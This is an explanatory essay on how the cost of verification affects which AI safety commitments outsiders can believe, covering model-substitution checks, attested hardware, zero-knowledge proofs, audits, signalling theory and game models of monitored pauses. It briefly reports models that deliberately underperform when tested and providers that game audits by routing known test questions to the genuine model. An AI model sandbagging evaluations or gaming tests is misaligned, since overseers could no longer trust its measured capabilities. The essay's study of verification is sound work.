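# How the Cost of Verification Shapes Which AI Safety Commitments Become Credible

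## What it means to prove a safety commitment, and what the proof costs

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company or a state about what it will or will not do with AI. Companies have promised to test their models before release, to hire outside auditors and to hold back systems they judge too dangerous. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders usually have little more than the company's word that it keeps them. Verification means giving outsiders evidence instead. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early report on the subject, described the aim as "verifiable claims", meaning claims about an AI system that other parties can assess.

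One simple promise a company can make is "the model we serve you is the model we tested." The company runs safety tests on a model, publishes the scores and then sells access through an API, which lets customers send prompts to the company's computers and get text back. Customers usually see only that text. The company has a commercial reason to serve something else, because a smaller model costs less to run, as does a "quantized" copy of the same model, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. The motive may also be innocent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider under heavy load might route requests to a less busy variant.

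Cai and colleagues show what customers would have to establish to confirm, from the answers alone, that an API serves the advertised model. For every prompt x, the probability that the API returns an answer y, P_actual(y|x), must equal the probability under the advertised model, P_spec(y|x). They tried the available tests on open models. Text classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's output from that of its quantized copy scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is yielded a family name and a developer at best, and a hidden instruction could often make it give the wrong ones. A provider could also cheat by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Or it could use the genuine model with probability p and a cheaper one otherwise, giving customers the mixture p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt, which is harder to detect the closer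 p is to 1.

Statistical tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects a 10% substitution from a few hundred requests, and it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 plain honest services in the trial. But the auditor has to score the responses locally, which requires a copy of the genuine model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas outsiders have no copy of a frontier company's closed model to compare against. Even a perfect match would show only that the two models are the same, not that anyone had tested either of them.

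So the outsider needs three things: a fixed identity for the tested model, evidence that the stated test ran on that model with the stated result, and evidence with each answer that the same model produced it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that supplies all three for a small open model. It works roughly like this:

1. The company and the auditor each send encrypted files to a protected area of a computer that neither of them can look into. The company sends the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the auditor sends the test.
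2. The protected area computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It runs the test and signs a statement that ties the two fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When the company later loads a model to serve customers, the protected area computes the fingerprint again and stops if it differs from the one in the log. Each answer then carries a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

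*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of four large vendors (Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and found no model API that offers evidence of this sort. Three of the four offer tools that produce test reports, but none of the three signs the results cryptographically.

In this example the company is the prover, which produces evidence about a computation. The verifier is the customer, auditor, regulator or rival who checks that evidence. A commitment is provable if the verifier can check whether the company kept it, without relying on the company's word. "Credible" is a broader term for a commitment that outsiders have reason to believe because a breach would be discovered, impossible or unprofitable. A promise can therefore be credible without proof if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Such promises are the subject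 of the economic theory of signals.

### Five kinds of commitment

Promises differ a good deal in what a verifier would have to see.

1. Which model the company serves. This is the example above. The evidence has to accompany every answer, so its cost recurs with every request.
2. That a stated test ran, with a stated result. The company can pay for this proof once per model. It would show that the score is genuine, though not that the test was a good one, or that the model did its best. Some models deliberately underperform when someone tests them.
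3. How the company trained a model. A company might promise that it used no more than a certain amount of computing, or that it kept dangerous material out of the training data. Here the computation in question can run for months across thousands of chips.
4. That a company or state is keeping to a limit or a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic also conceded, in words that Verdict quotes, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".
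5. How the company conducts itself: whom it employs on safety, what its board reviews, and when it decides to release or withhold a model.

Most current promises concern conduct. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord set no deadlines, but the companies added some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor under contract and a published roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline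 for finishing their work.

Keeping to a pause is hard to prove for a different reason, which is that it means proving a negative. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that no secret training run exists anywhere, it would have to account for everything it might be hiding. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check AI agreements, suggests a partial way around this. The supply of AI chips is finite and in principle countable, so the more chips a state can account for, the fewer remain for a hidden project. The study acknowledges that this method fails to the extent that somebody is making chips in secret.

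### The four costs of checking

Verification occupies chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers, whether it involves producing a proof, encrypting data or repeating part of a calculation. This burden is usually measured as overhead, which is the computing, time or money that verification adds, as a percentage or multiple of what the unverified computation requires.

Proving a commitment also takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on the situation. Someone chatting with a model will not wait several minutes for a proof with each answer, but a regulator examining a training run that lasted months can probably wait a week. Building the tools for checking takes even longer. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. A new mechanism inside AI chips would need several years just to reach a meaningful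 share of the world's computing.

Proving a safety commitment also costs money. Some of it pays for computing, since chips are expensive, but a human audit uses very little computing and a lot of expert time. Agreements between states might also require inspections, special network hardware and a neutral data centre under joint control.

Verification can also expose secrets. A company's weights, training data and methods are much of what it has to sell, and verifiers have secrets too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may have to contain some of that knowledge. A company that sees the questions in advance can also train its model to pass the test. Harack and colleagues cite fear of exposure as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol. Inspectors would have had to gather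 information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

A prover can often lower one of these costs by raising another. Giving the verifier the weights and letting them rerun a few prompts is probably the least compute-intensive way to check which model a company serves, but it reveals the company's most valuable secret. Cryptographic methods mostly use more computing to keep such secrets hidden.

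### Four ways of checking

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the private inputs. The company publishes a fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the prompt, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the company or the maker of its chips, so this method requires the least trust of the four. But it has a heavy overhead, and the proof covers only the exact statement proved. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a proof that some piece of code is safe doesn't show that the system now answering is running that code.

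Schnabl and colleagues used attested hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and using one is called confidential computing. The hardware produces an attestation, a statement that identifies the software loaded in the TEE and is signed with a secret key that nobody can extract. The verifier must trust the hardware vendor and trust that no attacker has broken in through physical tampering or side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which vendor to trust. This strengthens the evidence but weakens secrecy, because a single broken TEE can leak the data. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a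 determined attack by the United States or China.

An attestation is also of little use to a verifier who does not know what the attested software does. *Crypto x AI* describes fixing this by binding an audit of the code to the code's fingerprint. The verifier then needs only the fingerprint and some confidence in the auditor.

The third method, sampled re-execution, needs no special mathematics or hardware. During a training run, the company saves its intermediate states and publishes a hash commitment to each, a short fingerprint that makes any later change to the data detectable. Afterwards the verifier picks a few stretches of the run at random, repeats them and compares the results. *OVIG* (2026), one such scheme for training, is unusually explicit about its assumptions. The company must not be able to predict which stretches the verifier will pick, it must keep the evidence available,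 and most members of the committee that does the checking must be honest. The scheme also offers no privacy for data that the committee opens in a dispute. Re-execution can test only the run that the company recorded, so it cannot reveal a second run that the company never declared.

Human audit is the oldest of the four and the only one that can check a developer's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That access can include models, staff interviews and governance records. The verifier, here anyone who reads the auditor's report, must trust the auditor's competence and independence, and independence is harder to trust when the company pays the auditor. The verifier must also trust what the company chose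 to show. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. Only at the highest can auditors rule out that the company has materially deceived them, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Because companies keep changing their systems, a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Would cheaper checking make more promises believable?

Arms control gives some reason to think that cheaper verification would let outsiders believe more promises. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles, developed late in the Cold War, with widening the options for agreement and eventually enabling the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. States held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had worked out how to verify it. A separate question is which promises outsiders could not believe however much was spent on checking them.

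It is less clear that cost is what holds AI companies back. Ansari thinks attested answers from commercial models now depend on vendors' product decisions, since the underlying hardware is already in production. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have together shown how organisations can inspect each other's code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the industry could apply that approach at scale today. If they are right, lowering the cost would remove only one obstacle, and perhaps not the largest.

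Even a sound proof that takes few resources to produce may cover less than a customer assumes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. Attestation can establish that the declared code ran, but the agent may have acquired new tools without anyone noticing since it was last examined.

Some promises give a verifier nothing to check. Harack and colleagues exclude declarations of intent from their study on the ground that only observable actions and outcomes are verifiable. By that standard, much of company conduct can't be verified. Minutes can show that a board committee met in January, but they can hardly show that it would have stopped a profitable release. A promise to withhold a dangerous model can't be verified either, because it depends on a decision that nobody has made yet and that the company can revise. In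 February 2026, as Dawn reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to withhold models that might be dangerous in cases where competitors had nearly caught up.

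## Economic theory of signals and costly disclosure

A company can make a promise in the same words whether or not it intends to keep it. Economists first worked through this problem for job applicants, who all have reason to call themselves able. Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that education could reveal an applicant's ability to an employer even if it taught nothing useful for the job, provided that able people found it less costly to acquire.

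Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount y of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer sets a standard s, and pays 2 to anyone with at least that much education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the standard nets 2 − s, which is less than the 1 available without studying if s is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − s/2, which is more than 1 if s is below 2. With any standard between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers meet it, and the employer is right to believe that education indicates productivity.

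The same condition works for promises. Let B be what a sender gains if others believe the promise, C_H what the signal costs an honest sender and C_D what it costs a dishonest one. The signal separates the two when

C_H < B < C_D.

Two more results from Spence's example matter for AI companies. If the employer raises the standard from 1.1 to 1.9, productive workers spend 0.95 instead of 0.55 and the employer learns nothing extra. If education costs both groups of workers the same, the employer can't use it to tell them apart, yet everyone may still buy it. For example, if the groups are equal in size and the employer pays 1.5 with the qualification and 1 without, everyone will get the qualification as long as it costs less than 0.5. The same would presumably happen with a safety certificate that any company could buy for the same fee.

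### Four ways to attach a cost to a promise

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to governments. A leader can "tie hands" by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking, or "sink costs" by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often muddled. Tying hands is a commitment because it changes the sender's later incentives, whereas a sunk cost leaves them unchanged and can only reveal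 what the sender already wanted.

Quek noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) that Fearon's two cases differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example from CSET |
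|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

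Interpretable models are ones whose inner workings people can follow. A company that invests in them presumably gets some use out of the investment if it goes on to release well-understood models, but wastes it if it abandons the plan.

A public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a breach. If customers would catch the company cheating with probability p, and it would then lose L, its expected loss from cheating is p × L. A company that could gain $20 million by secretly serving a cheaper model, and would lose $100 million if caught, has reason to keep its word only if p is above 20%. For customers who see only the model's text, p may well be lower than that. Cheaper checking can raise p, which makes even an ordinary public promise more credible.

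### Does a signal have to hurt?

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states that a credible signal must be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. For example, a leader who makes a public threat bears a cost for backing down, but a leader who means the threat won't back down. People often miss this distinction when they summarise the theory as "talk is cheap" and conclude that a credible signal must be expensive.

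Spending that anyone can afford fails this test. Suppose a company with billions in revenue announces a $10 million safety fund. If the goodwill is worth more than $10 million, a company that plans to cut corners will set up the same fund. It may even value the goodwill more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs do not help much, because an aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm while it builds the technology, and so would accept the same costs.

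A sound proof is the opposite case. A company that ran the tested model can prove it and pays only the overhead. A company that ran something else would have to forge a proof of a false statement, and designers of zero-knowledge proofs typically aim to make forgery take roughly 2^100 steps or more, a number with over thirty digits. If the mathematics and the software are right, no company can afford C_D. C_H can then fall from 40 to 10 to almost nothing without making the proof less credible, and the condition gets easier to meet because more honest companies will find a proof worth buying.

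With the other technical methods, C_D is finite. For attested hardware, it is roughly the price of breaking into a trusted execution environment. For sampled re-execution, it is the chance that the sample exposes the cheating, multiplied by the penalty. A verifier offered cheaper evidence should therefore find out why it is cheaper. A faster way of producing the same proof lowers only C_H. But if the saving comes from repeating fewer segments of a training run, or from accepting chips that are easier to tamper with, C_D also falls and the evidence is weaker.

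Generative AI has weakened many everyday signals by lowering C_D. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* examines how organisations judge job candidates and business ideas. Signals such as a good application are useful because producing them takes knowledge and effort that not everybody has. Once a chatbot can supply both, weak candidates can easily send the signals that used to separate them from strong ones.

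Experiments offer some support for the view that signals must hurt the sender as an account of what people find credible, but less as advice about whom to trust. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war over territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost, so only the high cost raised it. Tied hands gave the same pattern (4.45, 4.18, 4.91), and installment costs had a weaker effect. With reducible costs, the rating rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95, even though the country recovered the cost if it carried out its threat, so an honest sender lost nothing overall.

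There are two reasons for some caution about these numbers. The zero-cost versions of tied hands and reducible costs are equally worthless signals that differ only in wording, yet their ratings differ by more than a point. A threat of war is also quite different from a promise of restraint.

In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) found that recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken the sender more effort, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients for their beliefs, they did not expect higher-effort promises to be more reliable.

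The view is stronger when applied to intentions, because no proof can cover them and what a company willingly gives up may be the best evidence available. Expensive proofs also provide a little evidence of intentions, since a company that buys them early shows that it cares about something they bring. That evidence will weaken as proofs get cheaper, but the facts they prove will be as certain as before.

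### Who pays for proof, and what silence then reveals

An honest company still has to decide whether proof is worth the money. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, analysed the case where disclosure is free. Suppose a model's safety quality q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The company knows q, buyers do not, and buyers pay 100 times the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 0.5 and pay 50, so every company above 0.5 gains by proving its quality. The average among the remaining silent companies is then 0.25, buyers pay them 25, and every company above 0.25 wants to disclose as well. This continues until every company but the worst has disclosed. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without a disclosure law as long as buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

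Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied what happens when disclosure has a cost, which in Verrecchia's case included the harm from giving rivals useful information. Let V be the most that buyers would pay (100 above) and c the cost of a proof. A company that proves its quality nets Vq − c. If every company below some threshold t stays silent, the average quality of that group is t/2 and buyers pay Vt/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

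Vt − c = Vt/2, and so t = 2c/V.

With V = 100 this gives:

| Cost of proof | Who stays silent | Average quality of the silent | What buyers pay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody but the very worst | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The lowest fifth | 0.1 | 10 |
| 40 | The lowest four fifths | 0.4 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 0.5 | 50 |

When proof costs 10, buyers can infer that a silent company's quality is low. When it costs 40, they can infer only that quality is below 0.8, and many of the silent companies are better than average. When it costs 50, even a perfect company would net only 100 − 50 = 50 from proving its quality, the same as it would get by staying silent, so buyers learn nothing from silence.

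Cheaper proof can hurt weak companies. If the cost falls from 40 to 10, the net payoff of a company with quality 0.9 rises from 50 to 80, while that of a company with quality 0.1 falls from 40 to 10. The weakest companies therefore have a reason to resist cheap verification. Total spending on proof doesn't necessarily fall either. One fifth of companies pay for proof when it costs 40, and four fifths do when it costs 10, so spending averages 8 across all companies in both cases. The average peaks at 12.5, when proof costs 25.

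The average price across all companies is 50 in every row of the table, so in this model the companies jointly lose whatever they spend on proof. Spence found much the same with education, where everyone would be better off without signalling if the two groups are equal in size. But both models leave out the main use of safety information, which is to guide people's decisions. For example, a hospital that learns that an AI model is unsafe can decline to use it.

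Some promises can only be kept or broken, such as a promise to serve the same model that was tested. Suppose customers believe that nine companies in ten keep this promise, and would pay 100 if they were certain. While no company offers proof, each can already charge 90, so proof is worth buying only if it costs less than 10. Once all the honest companies offer proof, a company without it earns nothing, so proof is worth buying at any cost below 100. If proof costs between 10 and 100, the market can therefore settle with either every honest company proving its promise or none doing so. This may partly explain why Ansari found no large vendor offering attested answers. Customers who already trust their vendor will pay little extra for certainty, and while no vendor offers proof, customers have no reason to distrust any one vendor for not offering it. If one large customer or regulator insisted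 on proof, that might be enough to get every honest company to provide it.

In 1979, Robert Townsend considered what economists call costly state verification, in which the recipient of a report pays to check it. A borrower knows how well a project went, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If the lender does not audit at random, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender audits, through bankruptcy, only when the borrower reports being unable to pay it.

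Townsend's general principle is to check whichever report a dishonest sender would want to make. For a borrower that is a report of failure, which is usually rare, so the lender seldom has to pay for an audit. An AI company gains by reporting success, such as a model passing its safety tests, and it may do so at nearly every release. A verifier who followed the principle could therefore have to check nearly every release, so the price of each check matters much more than in lending. Checking a random sample of reports can reduce the total cost. If a false report earns the company 10 and being caught would cost it 100, checking slightly more than one report in ten is enough to make lying unprofitable.

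### When silence and proof are hard to read

The threshold model assumes that buyers know what a proof costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) instead assumes that only the company knows. Uncertainty about the cost can then lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is silent because its quality is poor or because proof is expensive. This would often apply to AI companies, since much of the cost may be the risk to their secrets, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

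The most capable laboratories may even be the most likely to stay silent. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. Publishing a warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Suppose publishing is worth 10 to the laboratory and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If an advanced laboratory loses 8 when the rival speeds up and a less advanced one loses 4, their expected losses from publishing are 4 and 2. The advanced laboratory will publish only if verifying the evidence and removing sensitive details costs less than 6, while the less advanced one will publish if it costs less than 8. Rewarding publication leads both to publish more warnings, but in some cases it also makes the rival speed up after a larger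 share of them. Ding finds that adding a confidential reporting channel alongside the public one can make each public warning less likely to provoke the rival.

Audiences also misread signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts. Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) studies how developers signal that their technology is good for society, such as through ethics principles, audits and fairness scores. The meaning of such a signal depends on how people come to use it, and it can decay once companies learn that the signal brings rewards.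 A mathematical proof is less prone to this because it establishes one exact statement, but customers can still mistake a valid proof that a test ran for evidence that the model is safe.

A company can exploit that mistake by proving whatever is cheap to prove. Suppose buyers care equally about two test scores, but proving the score on a short quiz costs 1 while proving the score on a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs 40. By the formula above, 98% of companies will prove the first score and only 20% the second. Buyers who consider the scores separately will draw the right conclusion when either is missing, but those who accept proof of the first in place of proof of the second will pay too much.

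Something like this selection already happens with ordinary disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Of the 13 companies it covered, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Makers of healthy food tend to add nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often do not. Mandatory labels have made the bad attributes visible and shifted demand.

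For AI, this suggests that a regulator or a large buyer should fix the list of claims in advance, so that a missing proof is easy to notice. But a list doesn't make an expensive proof cheaper. This leaves the dilemma Rosenstock describes: companies can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, while expensive signals may keep them from competing successfully.

Yoder argues that signals of peaceful intent often require large sacrifices from honest senders. A state that wants to look willing to fight can make a public threat, and it loses nothing by doing so if it means what it says. A state that wants to look peaceful usually has to give something up, such as weapons, which leaves it more exposed to third parties even if it is sincere. Honest states therefore send weaker signals, which dishonest ones can copy. Yoder claims that reassurance is harder than threatening, not that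 it is impossible.

How far this applies to AI depends on the promise. A company that proves which model it serves gives up some computing and perhaps some speed, so the objection is weak in that case. A company that stops training loses ground to every rival that continues. For such a company, C_H may well be larger than B, and a cheaper proof that it has stopped barely changes the calculation. The calculation would change if its rivals stopped too.

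Patell and Guest point out that a state's promise of restraint has to hold even after AI has made that state far stronger, when public disapproval or foreign retaliation may no longer matter much to it. The government's aims may also have changed by then. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, although no sum may be large enough. They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared attack extremely difficult or impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. An adversary would then have to verify that every advanced system it knew about had these limits, and that no other advanced systems existed.

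## Models of rivals who must pay to monitor each other

Rival companies or states might each be better off if they all stopped training at the same time, but each would then have a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assigns numerical payoffs to the dilemma for two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. Each can pause its work on more capable AI or advance. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

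| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. The leader therefore advances either way, and so does the follower, so each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so neither country has reason to believe the other's.

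The payoffs follow from a few assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and it expects half the control if both countries pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- advancing alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
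- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- pausing alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose these inputs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Monitoring can make the promise to pause credible if it gives the honest country time to respond. In Gan's game, the leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, the rate per month at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m in advance and then decides whether to pause or cheat. If monitoring exposes cheating in time, the honest country restarts its programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the honest country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

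Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheats expects a payoff of 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q, and one that keeps its promise gets 2.5. The two are equal when q = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Detection can be this unreliable and still deter cheating because a country gains only 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time.

The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Write C for the payoff when both pause (2.5), T for advancing alone (3.2) and R for racing (1.0). Deterrence then requires

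m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so w starts at 12 and the lower bound is 0.383/12 ≈ 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months.

The upper bound comes from what each country is willing to pay. Cooperation is worth C − R = 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs ηm, with η = 27. Neither country will therefore accept more than

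m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556.

Cooperation is possible only if the lower bound is no higher than the upper one, which is true at the start of the pause. Each country then pays 0.86 for monitoring and is left with 1.64, which is better than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than reliably catching it. At the minimum intensity needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Neither country will pay for more than a 49% chance of timely detection. A 90% chance would require 0.192 findings a month, more than three times the highest rate either will pay for.

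### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles when research computing quadruples. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74, because much of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and extra chips do not make those ideas spread faster.

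A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to discover the cheating, so deterrence needs more frequent findings.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed | Within the limit of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The two bounds meet when w = ξη/(C − R) = 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth.

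Whether cooperation is supportable depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation is supportable through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up, and the game no longer applies. At double the price, the countries need 13.8 months but have only 12 on the first day, so cooperation is never supportable.

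The last supportable date also depends on how quickly the honest country can restart after a finding. If restarting takes two months, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The countries can also lengthen the agreement by making it more valuable. Gan estimates that cooperation lasts through month 25.5 if they also commit to equal safety research and verify it. The gain remains as long as the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

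### How far to trust the dates

Monitoring makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. Even after both have paid for monitoring, a country that expects the other to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 only when it discovers the cheating in time and restarts, and 0.6 otherwise, which averages about 0.73 at the minimum monitoring intensity.

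The dates depend heavily on the assumed risks of catastrophe. The game's risks are milder than those in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper, where racing from the start carries an 80% risk and completing a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk. With the higher risks, a country that caught its rival cheating early would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, cooperation lasts about three days at the original price and 5.3 months at half that price. I would therefore give little weight to "month 18.9" and more to the direction of the effects.

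When rivals are closer in computing power, the follower also catches up sooner. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the original price of monitoring, but one could start at half that price.

Gan also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. A follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but if the leader waits out the 36 months and then restarts, the leader still reaches the scenario's final milestone first. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

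### From states to companies

Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a related model to three competing laboratories in one country. Each chooses how much of its computing to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, each devotes half, and they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

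A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If it slows to the rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 contains no such pledge, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

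Companies, like states, are tempted to cheat. If all three laboratories slow down equally, their relative positions stay the same, and each can still gain by advancing in secret. A laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Each laboratory would therefore want evidence that the others were also slowing down.

The upper bound on monitoring applies less well to companies. Countries can refuse inspection, but a government can require companies to accept it even if they would rather race, and can fine them. In the game between countries, the only punishment for cheating is a return to racing. If a fine lowered the payoff of a country caught cheating from 1.0 to −1.0, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 17%. This calculation extends Gan's arithmetic. The paper on laboratories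 includes no cost of monitoring, so it gives no equivalent of month 18.9 for companies.

How much a company would have to reveal depends on what it promises. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for a single laboratory by what a regulator would have to observe:

- For a pause in which all computing serves customers, the regulator must see that no computing trains or improves models.
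- If safety research may continue, the regulator must also see that the computing set aside for it really does safety research.
- For minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research, the regulator must know how the company classifies its work.
- If researchers may use only models that are several months old, the regulator must know which model they use.
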